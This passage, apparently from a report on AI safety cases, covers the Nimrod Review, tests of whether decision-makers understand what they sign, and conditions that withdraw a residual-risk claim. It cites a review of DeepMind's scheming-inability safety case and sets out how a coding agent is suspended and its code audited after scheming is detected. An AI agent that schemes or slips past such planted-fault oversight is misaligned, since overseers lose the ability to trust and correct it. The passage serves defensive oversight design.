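Whoever reads the residual-risk statement and decides whether to go ahead can also be wrong. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official Nimrod Review, concluded in 2009 that the safety case had been the best chance to find the design flaws behind the accident, and called the work on it "a lamentable job from start to finish".

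Three organisations had handled the aircraft's safety case. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, while giving its customer the impression that the work was complete. The Ministry of Defence team that accepted the work had put a relatively junior person in charge of it without adequate supervision. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, endorsed the work without reading BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Having more people sign a safety case does little good if they all share the same belief and each expects someone else to have read it.

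In the study that includes the RobotCorp trial, Barrett and colleagues propose that decision-makers complete a personal understanding statement. This is a small assurance case whose top claim is that the signer understands enough to make this particular decision. The signer must understand the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and why the organisation is considering this decision instead of an alternative. For each of these, the signer must show that they can reason about it, explain it, predict what would follow from a change, challenge it and revise it.

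Nobody can master every detail of a large safety case, so signers may rely on other people's understanding if they say in the statement where they do so and why that trust is justified. They also list what they do not understand and say whether the decision depends on it. At the software company, a manager can sign without knowing how the code repository enforces its approval rule, as long as a specialist has tested the rule. But a manager who does not know why the expected number of faults rises from five to 19 should not sign yet, because the decision depends on understanding that increase.

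Some of the proposed tests resemble those given to the reviewer. In one, an expert plants an error in the safety case and asks the decision-maker to find it. In another, the expert changes a fact, such as how well the oversight works, and records the decision-maker's prediction of the consequences before revealing them. The software company's manager might have to predict how the 19 would change if the planted faults turned out to be easier to spot than real ones.

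Barrett and colleagues devised these tests but have not tried them on decision-makers. Writing the statements did make members of their team admit to gaps, even though they had worked on the case. One member was unsure how well the oversight controls performed because the member had had no chance to measure them.

Finding a single planted error is weak evidence, since a manager who finds only half of such errors would pass half the time. The tests also cannot show whether a manager who understands a risk will refuse it under pressure. They should at least catch somebody who has not read the safety case, which would have exposed part of what went wrong with the Nimrod. In large organisations, a chief executive may rely on a technical director, who relies on a research head, who relies on safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues leave open how to show that such a chain of trust is justified.

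### When to withdraw the claim

A statement of residual risk should include an expiry date and the conditions that would invalidate it sooner. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* criticises DeepMind's argument for lacking both a justified period of validity and a description of the behaviour that would invalidate it. These omissions matter because the argument relied on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which developers want their models to have. For example, a model that understands its own situation better is a more useful product.

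A fixed date also keeps readers from mistaking old evidence for new. Anthropic plans to publish its risk reports every three to six months. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an assessment of AI agents inside four developers, states that it covers 16 February to 16 March 2026.

For the software company, any of these events should suspend the claim:

- The supplier changes the agent's version, tools or permissions.
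- A reviewer exceeds the limit of 30 changes a day.
- The reviewer misses five or more of the 60 faults that the company plants in a month.
- Customers report ten serious faults in a year.
- Somebody finds a way for a change to go live without approval.

The limit of five in 60 is a compromise. A reviewer whose true miss rate was still 2.7% would reach it in about 2% of months, which gives roughly a one-in-four chance of a false alarm over a year. If the miss rate returned to 20%, the test would almost certainly detect it within a month, and if it rose to 10%, the chance would be about 73%. The limit of ten reported faults is less sensitive because customers will not notice every fault, but it does not depend on planted faults resembling real ones.

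Such triggers work only if somebody checks them. Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months while its filters against bioweapons content were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Any claim that relied on those filters for these exchanges lost its support as soon as the filters were off, whether or not anybody had noticed. The company should therefore test regularly that its safeguards are running, for instance by submitting a harmless change without approval and confirming that the system blocks it.

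Withdrawing the claim does not undo harm that has already begun. Under RobotCorp's safety case, the agent is suspended after a confirmed detection of scheming, and staff trace and remove everything it has contributed to software under construction since the last verified version. Barrett and colleagues note that code may already be running in robots that customers have bought. The safety case therefore also requires an audit of every product that contains the agent's code, and a recall if the audit fails. It lists dangerous code that could remain after these steps as a residual risk.

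The software company should likewise decide in advance who can suspend the agent and what happens to its recent changes. The engineer who watches the planted-fault results should be able to suspend the agent without asking the manager who signed the statement, since that manager may be reluctant to admit the decision was wrong.
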